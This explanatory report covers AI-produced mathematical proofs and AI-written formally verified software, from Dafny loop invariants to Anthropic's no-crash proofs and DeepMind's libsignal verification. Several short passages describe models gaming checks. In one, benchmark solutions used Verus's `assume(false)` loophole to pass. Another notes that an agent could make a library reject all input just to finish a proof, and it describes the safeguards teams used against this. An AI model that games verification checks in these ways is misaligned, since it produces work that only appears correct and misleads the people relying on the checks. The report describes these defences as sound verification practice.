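Mathematicians have got further with another result from OpenAI's October release, about Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of L-functions with a real part very close to 1. Nobody had been able to rule them out, and if they existed they would imply many other results, including that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. OpenAI's model proved that they don't exist. Ben Green of Oxford then found a simpler proof through conversations with GPT-6 Astra. He claims no human originality for the proof, which Tao called "particularly elegant".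 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages with the help of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says he was trying to use more elementary tools, and the proof became shorter as a result.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, says a new competition to find the simplest proof is replacing the old races to be first. It quotes Bryce Kerr, who found another of the new proofs and generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. The competition to simplify proofs is a good sign for the Riemann proof, although an argument that draws on so much of number theory may not shrink to three pages.

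### Does an unreadable proof count as progress?

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and those that assume no more than Alpöge proved are now theorems. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers gives a guaranteed answer only if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, under that assumption, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough, or about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. The guarantee now holds without any assumption, and people can use it without understanding the 17 million lines.

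But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they disagree about how much a proof lacks without that explanation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code himself, called the result a historic moment. Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks extracting its ideas will take years. Maier argues that mathematics is a body of explanations that others can build on, and that for now nobody can explain this proof from start to finish.

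Tao has placed the three results announced on November 20 on a scale of how well people understand them, with the Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis at the least understood end. A proof's place on the scale can change, and people came to understand the Landau–Siegel proof much better within a month.

Mathematicians also lose something when AI solves a problem. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tao calls the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts, and people often discover other things while trying to solve them. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, and he found it emotional to see the proof because "it's what I really tried to do".

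### Are the systems superhuman?

The weakest sense of "superhuman" is faster and cheaper than experts. The systems are certainly faster. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to settle a problem close to ones that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on for most of a year. Their cost varies widely. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is far cheaper than a mathematician's time, but the several million dollars spent on Navier–Stokes would pay a small research group for years.

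It's harder to say whether they are better than the best experts at solving the problems they are given. Chess programs proved they were better by playing the world champion under the same rules, but nobody has held such a match in research mathematics. OpenAI's model failed to solve about nine in ten of its 4,000 problems, but we don't know how many a panel of specialists would have solved. The best system in October's round of First Proof solved nine of ten problems from different fields, and probably no single mathematician could do that in the time allowed.

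The most demanding sense of "superhuman" is settling problems that experts could not, and the record is strongest in this sense. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years despite mathematicians' interest in it. But an expert guided the proof, so it shows what Alpöge and Claude could do together. The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence of what a system can do with little mathematical guidance, although its agents could build on a strategy that people had published. On this evidence, it's fair to call the best systems superhuman at proving hard statements that people have chosen for them.

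Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. People chose the target, or at least the list of targets, in every one of these projects. Claude's August result is a partial exception because it came out of an attempt to prove something else, but that is still far from pursuing a research programme. The systems have also shown little sign yet of building new theories, as people did when they developed the number theory used in the Riemann proof. The long chain of theta lifts might grow into such a theory, but someone has to understand it first.

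The systems' clearest weakness is explaining their proofs. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. He also apologised for publishing a paper on the Euler equations that he described as "AI slop". But models can be decent tutors even when they write bad papers. Kerr and Green both learned a proof by questioning a model.

The most famous remaining problem is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026), another Quanta article, described it as still open on December 3. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% on prediction markets, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Among specialists, Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP differ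 is not far off, while Lance Fortnow, who sees no good approach to the problem, doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both started from an approach that somebody had already found, so P versus NP may be a harder test of whether a system can come up with its own.

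## How models write programs together with proofs of correctness

To prove a program correct, somebody first has to state its correctness as a theorem. This was easy for `rev`, the list-reversing program, because a Lean program is already a mathematical function. Most programs instead change the values of variables step by step, so the theorem has to relate the values before the program runs to the values afterwards.

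### From a program to a theorem

A precondition is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is one that must be true when it finishes. The theorem says that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. Here is a program in the language Dafny that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
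  ensures  s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The precondition follows the word `requires`, and the postcondition follows `ensures`. On each pass through the loop, the program raises *i* by 1 and adds the new *i* to *s*. If *n* is 4, *s* goes through the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10.

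The theorem covers every *n*, so a checker can't follow the loop to its end. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. The main invariant here is s = i(i+1)/2, which means *s* is the sum of the numbers up to *i*.

From the code and its invariants, the checker generates verification conditions, which are mathematical statements that together imply the theorem. To find the condition for one pass, it starts from the invariant and works backwards, replacing each variable with the value the code assigns to it:

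```
after the pass         s = i(i+1)/2
before s := s + i      s + i = i(i+1)/2
before i := i + 1      s + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2
```

The last line has to be true whenever the loop begins another pass. The proof of the whole program then goes like this:

- **Start:** *i* and *s* are both 0, and 0 = 0(0+1)/2. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n.
- **Each pass:** if s = i(i+1)/2, then adding i+1 gives i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, as required. The loop makes a pass only when i < n, so i+1 ≤ n.
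- **End:** the loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since i ≤ n as well, *i* equals *n*, and so s = n(n+1)/2.

The loop stops because n − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0. This is the same reasoning as in a proof by induction, with the invariant as the induction hypothesis.

A small mistake in the program breaks one of the conditions. If the two lines inside the loop were swapped, the program would add up the numbers from 0 to *n*−1, and the two sides of the condition for each pass would differ by 1. A poor choice of invariant makes the proof fail even when the program is correct. Without *i* ≤ *n*, the checker could prove only that *i* is at least *n* when the loop ends, and the postcondition wouldn't follow.

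Generating the conditions is mechanical, but finding the invariants takes thought. Models are getting good at finding them. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura reports that Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes for simpler distributed protocols, in which several computers have to agree on something.

### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

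Dafny passes its conditions to an automatic solver, a program that tries to prove or disprove statements about numbers, arrays and logic. Verus does the same for Rust programs. The programmer writes the program, its specification and the invariants, and often doesn't have to write any more of the proof. When the solver fails, the programmer adds intermediate assertions and tries again.

In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or model normally guides the proof with tactics, and the proof assistant shows the remaining goals after each one. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, describes a "syntax barrier" for the solver-based tools and a "search barrier" for proof assistants. A model using Dafny mostly has to write the right annotations in a language it has seen little of, while a model using Lean has to find a sequence of tactics that completes the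 proof.

De Moura thinks proof assistants suit AI better than solver-based tools such as Dafny. A solver that answers only pass or fail gives a model nothing to learn from, he argues, and its proofs often break when the solver is updated or someone rewords a specification. He created the proof assistant Lean, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also co-wrote Z3, the solver that Dafny uses. Proof assistants also require users to trust less code. A bug in Dafny's solver could let a false condition through, whereas Lean's kernel rechecks whatever its tactics produce.

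The two approaches are converging. Lean now has a tactic called `mvcgen` that generates verification conditions, and another called `grind` that uses methods from automatic solvers. De Moura says that when `grind` closes a goal in one step instead of fifty, a model has much less to search through.

### What verified software used to cost

The operating system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert are the classic examples of software that people verified by hand. Both teams published their main results in 2009.

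| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | About 5,900 lines of Coq (now Rocq) |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 32,000 lines of Coq |
| Work | About 20 person-years for the proof | About 3 person-years in all |
| Not verified | Assembly code and start-up code | Parser, assembler and linker |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, says that the kernel's correctness proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. The proof shows that the C code does only what a much shorter specification allows. It took 20 person-years, roughly nine times the work of designing and writing the kernel, which took about 2.2. About nine of the 20 person-years were one-off work on tools and libraries, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six.

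Establishing invariants took about 80% of the work in the larger of the two stages of seL4's proof. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, and many connect distant parts of the system. For example, if somebody holds the right to reply to a thread (a running task), that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant.

People using the kernel and adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in it before verification of the C code began in earnest. The verification found another 144, including typos that could crash the system.

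The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler translates C correctly. CompCert removes most of that assumption for programs compiled with it, because its proof shows that the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that 76% of the Coq code was the correctness proof and 14% was the compiler. By 2018 the project had grown to about 100,000 lines and had taken six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

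### What carries over from mathematics

A verification condition is an ordinary mathematical statement, so any prover can attempt it. But proofs about software tend to be long and shallow. They usually have to cover a great many individually easy cases, rather than depend on one surprising idea as a mathematical proof may.

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh et al., 2026) compares 1,046 mathematical proofs with 850 proofs about code. All came from the paper's proving service, also called Eureka, which is built around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open model with no special training for the task. The proofs about code used `cases`, a tactic that splits a goal according to the possible forms of a value, about 16 times as often as the mathematical proofs did. The mathematical proofs used tactics for algebra and inequalities three to four and a half times as often.

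Software proofs also rest on definitions written for one program. Mathlib doesn't cover these, so the prover has to build the theory first. Results from mathematics suggest that this makes proofs harder. On a set of problems about random processes, Eureka proved 97% of those stated with existing definitions, but 72% of those about objects that Mathlib doesn't define.

Unlike a theorem, a program may also change after it is proved correct, and its proof may then need updating. When the seL4 team added a simple new system call, updating the proof took less than a person-week. Another new feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the system, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

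Training on mathematics alone helped little with software. *VERINA* (2025) is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean that tests whether models can write programs, specifications and proofs. Despite its high score on miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved only 18.5% of VERINA with 128 attempts per task. General models given as many attempts proved 11% to 20%. The agent loop carried over to software much better. All four agents that Ganguly and colleagues list for VERINA, including Eureka, proved or refuted over 96% of its tasks. Some of the gain must come from newer models, since nobody ran all the systems on the same model.

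### Benchmarks of verified programming

Some tests supply the program and ask only for a proof. Others supply a specification and ask for both the program and the proof, a task that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call vericoding. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine general models, usually with five attempts per task:

| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | VERINA tasks solved by at least one model |
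|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 87% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 47% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 25% |

The scores exclude specifications that failed quality checks, and the Lean scores also exclude about 4,000 weaker specifications. The collections differ between languages, but the last column covers nearly the same tasks in all three and shows an equally wide gap. Dafny's solver did much of the proving. Verus also has a solver, but it has to handle the limited size of numbers in real Rust programs, and the models had been trained on less Verus code. In Lean, the models had to write the whole proof and were shown the remaining goals only a few times per task, while people working in Lean see them constantly.

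The models also produced some solutions that exploited loopholes in the checks. For example, Verus accepts the line `assume(false)` as a placeholder for missing code, and a program containing it passes every check. Bursuc and colleagues rejected such solutions automatically. They also inspected a sample of the successes and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The solutions in those cases legitimately met the specifications, but the specifications didn't quite describe the intended tasks.

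By 2026 agents had made Lean much less of an obstacle. In *P³* (2026), the model sketches the program and its proof together before writing either. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8% of the VERINA tasks when it wrote the program first and then the proof, and 72.0% when it planned both together. This makes sense because some correct programs are much easier to prove correct than others. A function that computes the sum up to *n* by adding *n* to the sum up to *n*−1 has the same structure as a proof by induction. A version that carries a running total may be faster, but its proof needs a more general helper theorem.

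CLEVER (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding benchmark of 161 programming problems. From a description in English, the model has to write a formal specification and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. The best systems in 2025 completed one of the 161 problems.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, and the best completed 59 problems. Many of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. The hidden specifications for 80 problems had errors, as CLEVER's developers agreed, and others matched only one of several reasonable readings of the English text. On the problems with sound specifications, the agents' success rates were as high as 96%. That figure relies partly on the agents' own judgement of whether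 their specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues inspected the best agent's work.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Early score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | Proof | 4.9% | 99.5% (Eureka) |
| VERINA, 189 tasks | Program and proof | 25%, nine models together | 74.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks | Program and proof | 23%, proof only | 100% (Eureka) |
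| CLEVER, 161 tasks | Specification, program and proofs | 0.6% | 37% |
| NTP4VC, 600 tasks | Proofs of verification conditions | 3% | 97.5% (Eureka) |

The one VERINA task that Eureka didn't prove is false because its statement lacks a precondition, and Eureka proved it false. Eureka's average cost, including failed attempts, was about 6 cents per task on VERINA and 9 cents on AlgoVeri. The NTP4VC result is perhaps the most relevant to practice, because the benchmark's conditions come from existing verification projects.

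Most of these tasks are still small, and either involve a single textbook function or come with the hard decisions already made. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore built a harder set called AEGIS (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). A model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another model wrote theorems about the translated programs.

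Proofs about realistic code have to deal with details that a mathematician can ignore. Suppose the program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* stores its results in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 4,294,967,295. The sum fits when *n* is 92,681 but not when *n* is 92,682. The theorem then needs an extra precondition, and the proof has to show that no step overflows. Proofs about AEGIS programs also have to show that the program never reads outside an array and keep track of every change to a list inside a loop.

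The team's prover, EasyProver, had resolved every VERINA task by proof or refutation, but it proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases and 31% of those that gave a program's full contract. Its success rate on true statements may be somewhat higher, because a model wrote the statements and some of the unproved ones could be false.

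### lean-zip

Agents have also verified complete pieces of software. zlib is a compression library used in many programs. De Moura describes how Kim Morrison, a colleague at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with very little guidance. Claude first wrote a plain, readable version that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved properties of that version. The last step, still under way when de Moura wrote, was to write a faster version and prove that it gives the same results.

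The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

```
decompress (compress data level) = data      for data smaller than 1 GiB
```

The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from zlib. The proof capped the number of steps, and 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) was small enough for the proof to work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

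Like `rev_rev`, the theorem would also hold for functions that left the data unchanged, so other theorems and the tests are needed to show that lean-zip handles zlib's format. Senjak (2018) had already proved by hand in Coq, as part of a doctoral thesis, that a compressor and decompressor for Deflate, the method inside zlib, undo each other. The lean-zip proof was new in that a general-purpose model did nearly all the work.

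An outside test followed in April 2026. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes using Claude to attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up when it saw that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, although such errors have affected ordinary compression libraries for decades.

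It did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files. That code used the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every Lean version up to that point. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. As with the verified kernel con-leche, the proofs don't cover the runtime, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed this bug.

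lean-zip isn't the only such project. De Moura reports that ten agents took a weekend to build Radix, a small programming language with five verified compiler optimisations and 52 theorems, and that he didn't write a line of its code.

### A processor interpreter in half an hour

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, went further and had agents write the program, its specifications and its proofs with nobody involved after the start. The task was to write an interpreter for RISC-V, an open design for processors. The interpreter had to carry out 47 RISC-V instructions in software.

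Before writing any code, an agent turned the text of the RISC-V manual into a plan. The plan separated pure calculation, which is easy to reason about, from tasks such as reading input and printing output. One agent wrote the calculations as functions in Rocq, and another wrote the specifications and proofs. When Rocq rejected an agent's work, it returned the error and the remaining proof goals, and that agent tried again. Finally, a tool translated the verified functions into C++, and 88 lines of unverified C++ connected them to the outside world.

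The JALR instruction, for example, jumps to an address calculated from a register (one of the processor's 32 storage slots) and saves the address of the next instruction so that the program can return later. The agents proved that JALR saves the correct return address, jumps to the right address, which is always even, and leaves memory and all other registers unchanged. Without this last property, an instruction could give the right result while corrupting other data.

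Claude Opus 4.7 finished everything within 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens. The Rocq code has 1,859 lines: 937 define the program, and 922 contain its specifications and proofs. The C++ version passed 265 tests that the model wrote, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs caused no crashes.

That is about one line of specification and proof for each line of program, whereas seL4 needed about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. The interpreter is much easier to verify, because each instruction is a short calculation and few of the properties connect one part of the program with another. The half hour therefore doesn't mean that an agent could verify an operating system kernel in a day.

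The specifications are also weaker evidence than those of seL4 because no person reviewed them. The one for JALR describes the jump address with the same helper functions as the program. If one of those functions were wrong, the mistake would appear on both sides of the equation and Rocq would still accept the proof. Tests could catch such a mistake, but the same model wrote them. The guarantee also depends on the tool that translates Rocq into C++, which Fang and Xiong assume is correct.

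They repeated the task with Dafny in place of Rocq. The agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but didn't finish the verification. The solver kept timing out without reporting why, and the agent kept guessing at new conditions. This seems to contradict the vericoding results, where models did best in Dafny by a wide margin. One explanation is that a solver can often finish a short function alone, while in a larger program it fails more often and the agent needs feedback on what went wrong. But this was a single run with each tool, and the Dafny version might have succeeded with more time.

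## Proving properties of existing software down to machine code

The proofs about lean-zip and the RISC-V interpreter concern programs written in Lean and Rocq, but processors run machine code, the simple instructions that a compiler produces. A proof about the source code doesn't show that the compiler translated it correctly. In the autumn of 2026 several teams used AI to prove facts about the machine code itself. They worked mostly on existing software, so nobody had to rewrite it in a language designed for proofs.

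Fonseca explains in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that engineers used to verify a small core of a system or a simplified model of it, rather than the whole system down to machine code. For example, the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, verified a model of it, first in Dafny and later in Lean, while the production system ran a separate program written in Rust. Tests could show that the two agreed on many inputs, but not on all of them. The developers could have generated the production code from Lean, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. Anyone debugging the system might also have had to trace the generated C code back to the Lean source.

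### Why start from the compiled program

A proof about a compiled program, or binary, holds even if the compiler made a mistake. Compilers sometimes turn correct source code into machine code that does something else. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes an experiment with known bugs of this kind in LLVM, which Rust's compiler and many others use to generate machine code. An AI agent had up to four hours per bug to find a valid Rust program that the bug would break. It built one Rust compiler with the bug and one with LLVM's fix, compiled the same source with both, and checked the expected output independently. A program that fails only when built with the unfixed compiler could still have a flawless proof about its Rust source code.

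The build process can also add code that isn't in the source files a programmer reads. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in the build of xz-utils, which contains the compression library liblzma. A proof about liblzma's C code wouldn't cover the backdoor, while a proof about the finished binary would have to. Even the proof about the binary might not expose the backdoor if it showed only that the program never crashes.

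Another way to avoid taking the compiler on trust is to verify it, as CompCert's developers did. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. With a verified compiler, engineers can prove properties of the C code, which is easier to follow than machine code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 such theorems about liblzma's decoder. Agents built the proofs, and people controlled the specifications. But a verified compiler's guarantee covers only programs compiled with it, and most C programs are compiled with GCC or Clang.

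Verifying binaries also lets one model of the processor serve many languages. C, C++ and Rust programs all become the same kinds of instruction, as does the assembly code that cryptographers write for speed. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the model can be simpler than a model of a source language. The C standard, for instance, leaves the result of many operations undefined, whereas a processor manual normally specifies what each instruction does.

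A proof about machine code is longer than one about source code. Compiling a program removes most of the variable names, types and structure that help a person follow it. The proof also has to cover everything else in the binary, such as the start-up code and the standard library.

### A few instructions, step by step

A model of a processor describes its state, meaning the contents of its registers and memory and the address of the next instruction. The model also specifies how each instruction changes that state. To prove something about a program, we start from what we know about the first state and work out what must be true after each step.

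Here is RISC-V code for a function that returns the byte at position *i* of a buffer of *n* bytes:

```
bgeu a1, a2, fail    if i ≥ n, jump to the error code
add  a0, a0, a1      address = start of buffer + i
lbu  a0, 0(a0)       load the byte at that address
ret                  return to the caller
```

At the start, register a0 holds the buffer's address *b*, a1 holds *i* and a2 holds *n*. If the program reaches the second line, it didn't jump, so *i* is less than *n*. After the second line, a0 holds *b* + *i*, which lies between *b* and *b* + *n* − 1. The third line therefore reads a byte inside the buffer.

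The calculation depends on details that may not be visible in the C code. The `u` in `bgeu` means the comparison is unsigned. With the signed version, `bge`, an *i* of −1 would pass the check because −1 is less than *n*, and the program would read the byte just before the buffer. The address could also wrap around if *b* + *n* exceeded the largest number a register can hold, so the proof relies on the whole buffer fitting in memory.

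Loops in machine code also need invariants, but the invariants have to describe registers and memory addresses instead of named variables. A typical binary in the largest of the recent projects has about 18,000 instructions.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

That project came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

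The team used tests that the libraries already had instead of specifications, which somebody would normally have had to write for each library. All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software, meaning that it runs the software on many random inputs and reports any crash. Each library has at least one harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's random bytes to the library. For example, a harness for a library that reads image files might treat the bytes as an image, try to open it and then free the memory.

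Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem about all inputs up to a certain size. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. The compiler combines the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program. It also inserts checks that stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't or does something the C standard leaves undefined.
2. Software combines this binary with Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux to generate a formal statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
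3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched binary, and Claude tries to prove that one.

The inserted checks matter because many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually just gets whatever byte is stored there, which might be part of somebody's password. With the checks, the same mistake stops the program, so a proof that it never crashes also rules out the mistake. In outline the theorem is:

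```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
for every response the modelled Linux can give,
and for every memory layout in the model:
    the program exits normally
```

Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails gives much the same guarantee as the main theorem about lean-zip. According to Fonseca, other harnesses compare a library with a reference version or check that an operation gives the same result when repeated.

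An agent that only had to finish the proof could have patched a library to reject every input, which would stop it from ever crashing but make it useless. To discourage this, the team penalised patches, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in a few weeks. Claude failed on some other targets. Anthropic said it would publish the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for libraries that needed no changes.

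### 180 million lines

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical binary has about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

*SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its proofs have about 221,000 lines of Lean for RISC-V and 264,000 for x86-64, the design used in most PCs, so adding the second processor more than doubled the total. The engine has 6,500 lines of C, which makes 75 lines of proof per line of code for both processors together, compared with about 27 for seL4. The ratio was 45 before the developers added optimisations to the engine, so the faster code was also harder to verify.

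The kernel has to check all these lines, and a new release of a library means a new binary. SafeJIT's developers reduce the repeated work by compiling each code generator as a separate function. When they change one, Lean mostly has to recheck only the proof about that function.

### Finding the bugs that fuzzing missed

Claude's attempts at proofs uncovered hundreds of bugs, although these libraries had already been fuzzed. According to OpenNET, one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because large inputs take longer to process.

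These bugs illustrate a general difference between fuzzing and proof. Suppose a program crashes only if an eight-byte field in a file contains one particular value. Trying every value at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. Good fuzzers do better by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can still miss the value. A prover can't finish a proof that every input is safe without dealing with that value.

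An input that crashes the program proves that it has a bug, and anyone can check this by running the program. A failed proof attempt is weaker evidence, since Claude may have missed a proof that exists.

OpenNET reports that Claude went beyond crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets the published standard for the zlib format. Claude also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. CPython has no formal specification of its own, so testing was the natural way to check the description for mistakes.

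### What the no-crash theorem leaves out

The theorems cover programs with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and no code loaded from outside the binary. Multiple threads can change the same data at the same moment, so a proof about them would have to account for every possible order of their steps. Much real software uses multiple threads, and most of it also loads shared libraries at startup.

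Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V and musl, a simpler C library. A user who compiles one of the 123 libraries for an ordinary PC gets a different binary, which the RISC-V theorem doesn't cover, and has to trust the compiler again. The bug fixes are in the source code, so they apply on every processor and may be more useful for now than the theorems. The 64 MB limit is less of a problem because it is a setting in the specification, and the team can raise it and repeat the proof.

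Lim and colleagues, who have long worked on fuzzing, object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications at all. A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and the theorem covers only that order. They illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its function for reading should limit each request to the bytes that remain:

```
correct limit    total size − bytes already read
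actual limit     total size
```

The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. Nothing has been read before that one read, so the two limits are the same and the harness never crashes. Suppose another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. The second read starts at byte 40 and takes 40 more, 16 of which lie past the end. Other programs are allowed to use the library this way, but the theorem covers only the harness.

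Lim and colleagues' remedy is a harness that uses part of its input to decide which functions to call, in what order and with what arguments. It allows only the orders that the library's rules permit, and all of them. Otherwise it would also report crashes caused by breaking those rules, such as reading from a stream that has already been closed. An agent works out the rules from the code and documentation. Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29 libraries and checked them by hand. They haven't shown that agents can complete proofs for these harnesses, and expect this to be harder because each proof has to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. They have published the harnesses as a challenge.

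### Signal's encryption

A program can run without crashing and still fail at its job. If a bug made a messaging app encrypt every message with the same key, the recipient could still read the messages and the app would pass most tests, but anyone who stole that key could read the whole conversation.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of this kind for libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The proofs apply to libsignal's machine code on 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

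Signal avoids reusing keys with a method called a ratchet. In simplified form, each phone keeps a secret chain key and calculates two things from it:

```
key for message i     = F(chain key i)
chain key i + 1       = G(chain key i)
```

*F* and *G* are easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, and the phone deletes each chain key after use. A thief who steals chain key 10 can therefore calculate the keys for message 10 and later ones, but not those for messages 1 to 9, a property called forward secrecy. The phones also regularly mix in new secrets that the thief doesn't have, so the thief can't calculate the keys that follow. This is called post-compromise security. Signal's current version, the Triple Ratchet, gets some of those secrets by a method designed to withstand quantum computers.

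The phones must first agree on a starting secret in a handshake called PQXDH. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps this secret from outsiders. They also proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security and authentication (each side is talking to the person it expects).

Security proofs for cryptographic protocols are of two kinds. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and shows that no sequence of messages lets an attacker get the key. A computational proof is more realistic. It allows the attacker to be any program with limited computing time, and shows that the attacker's chance of success is tiny as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

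People guided one agent as it wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The proving agents therefore couldn't make their task easier by changing the statement. Comparator's challenge file is meant to prevent the same thing.

The work took four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at over three million lines, and some reports put it at more than six million. The technical paper's figure of about 6.5 million lines of Lean is the most useful, because it counts every line the agents wrote in the published development. Those lines rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

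There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. Still, the 26,000 trusted lines are three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make a theorem mean less than it seems to. A team that verifies another ARM program can reuse the processor model but would need new specifications. As a test, Chaudhuri and colleagues put two old bugs back into the code. This checks the specifications, which would be too weak if a proof still succeeded for code with a known security bug.

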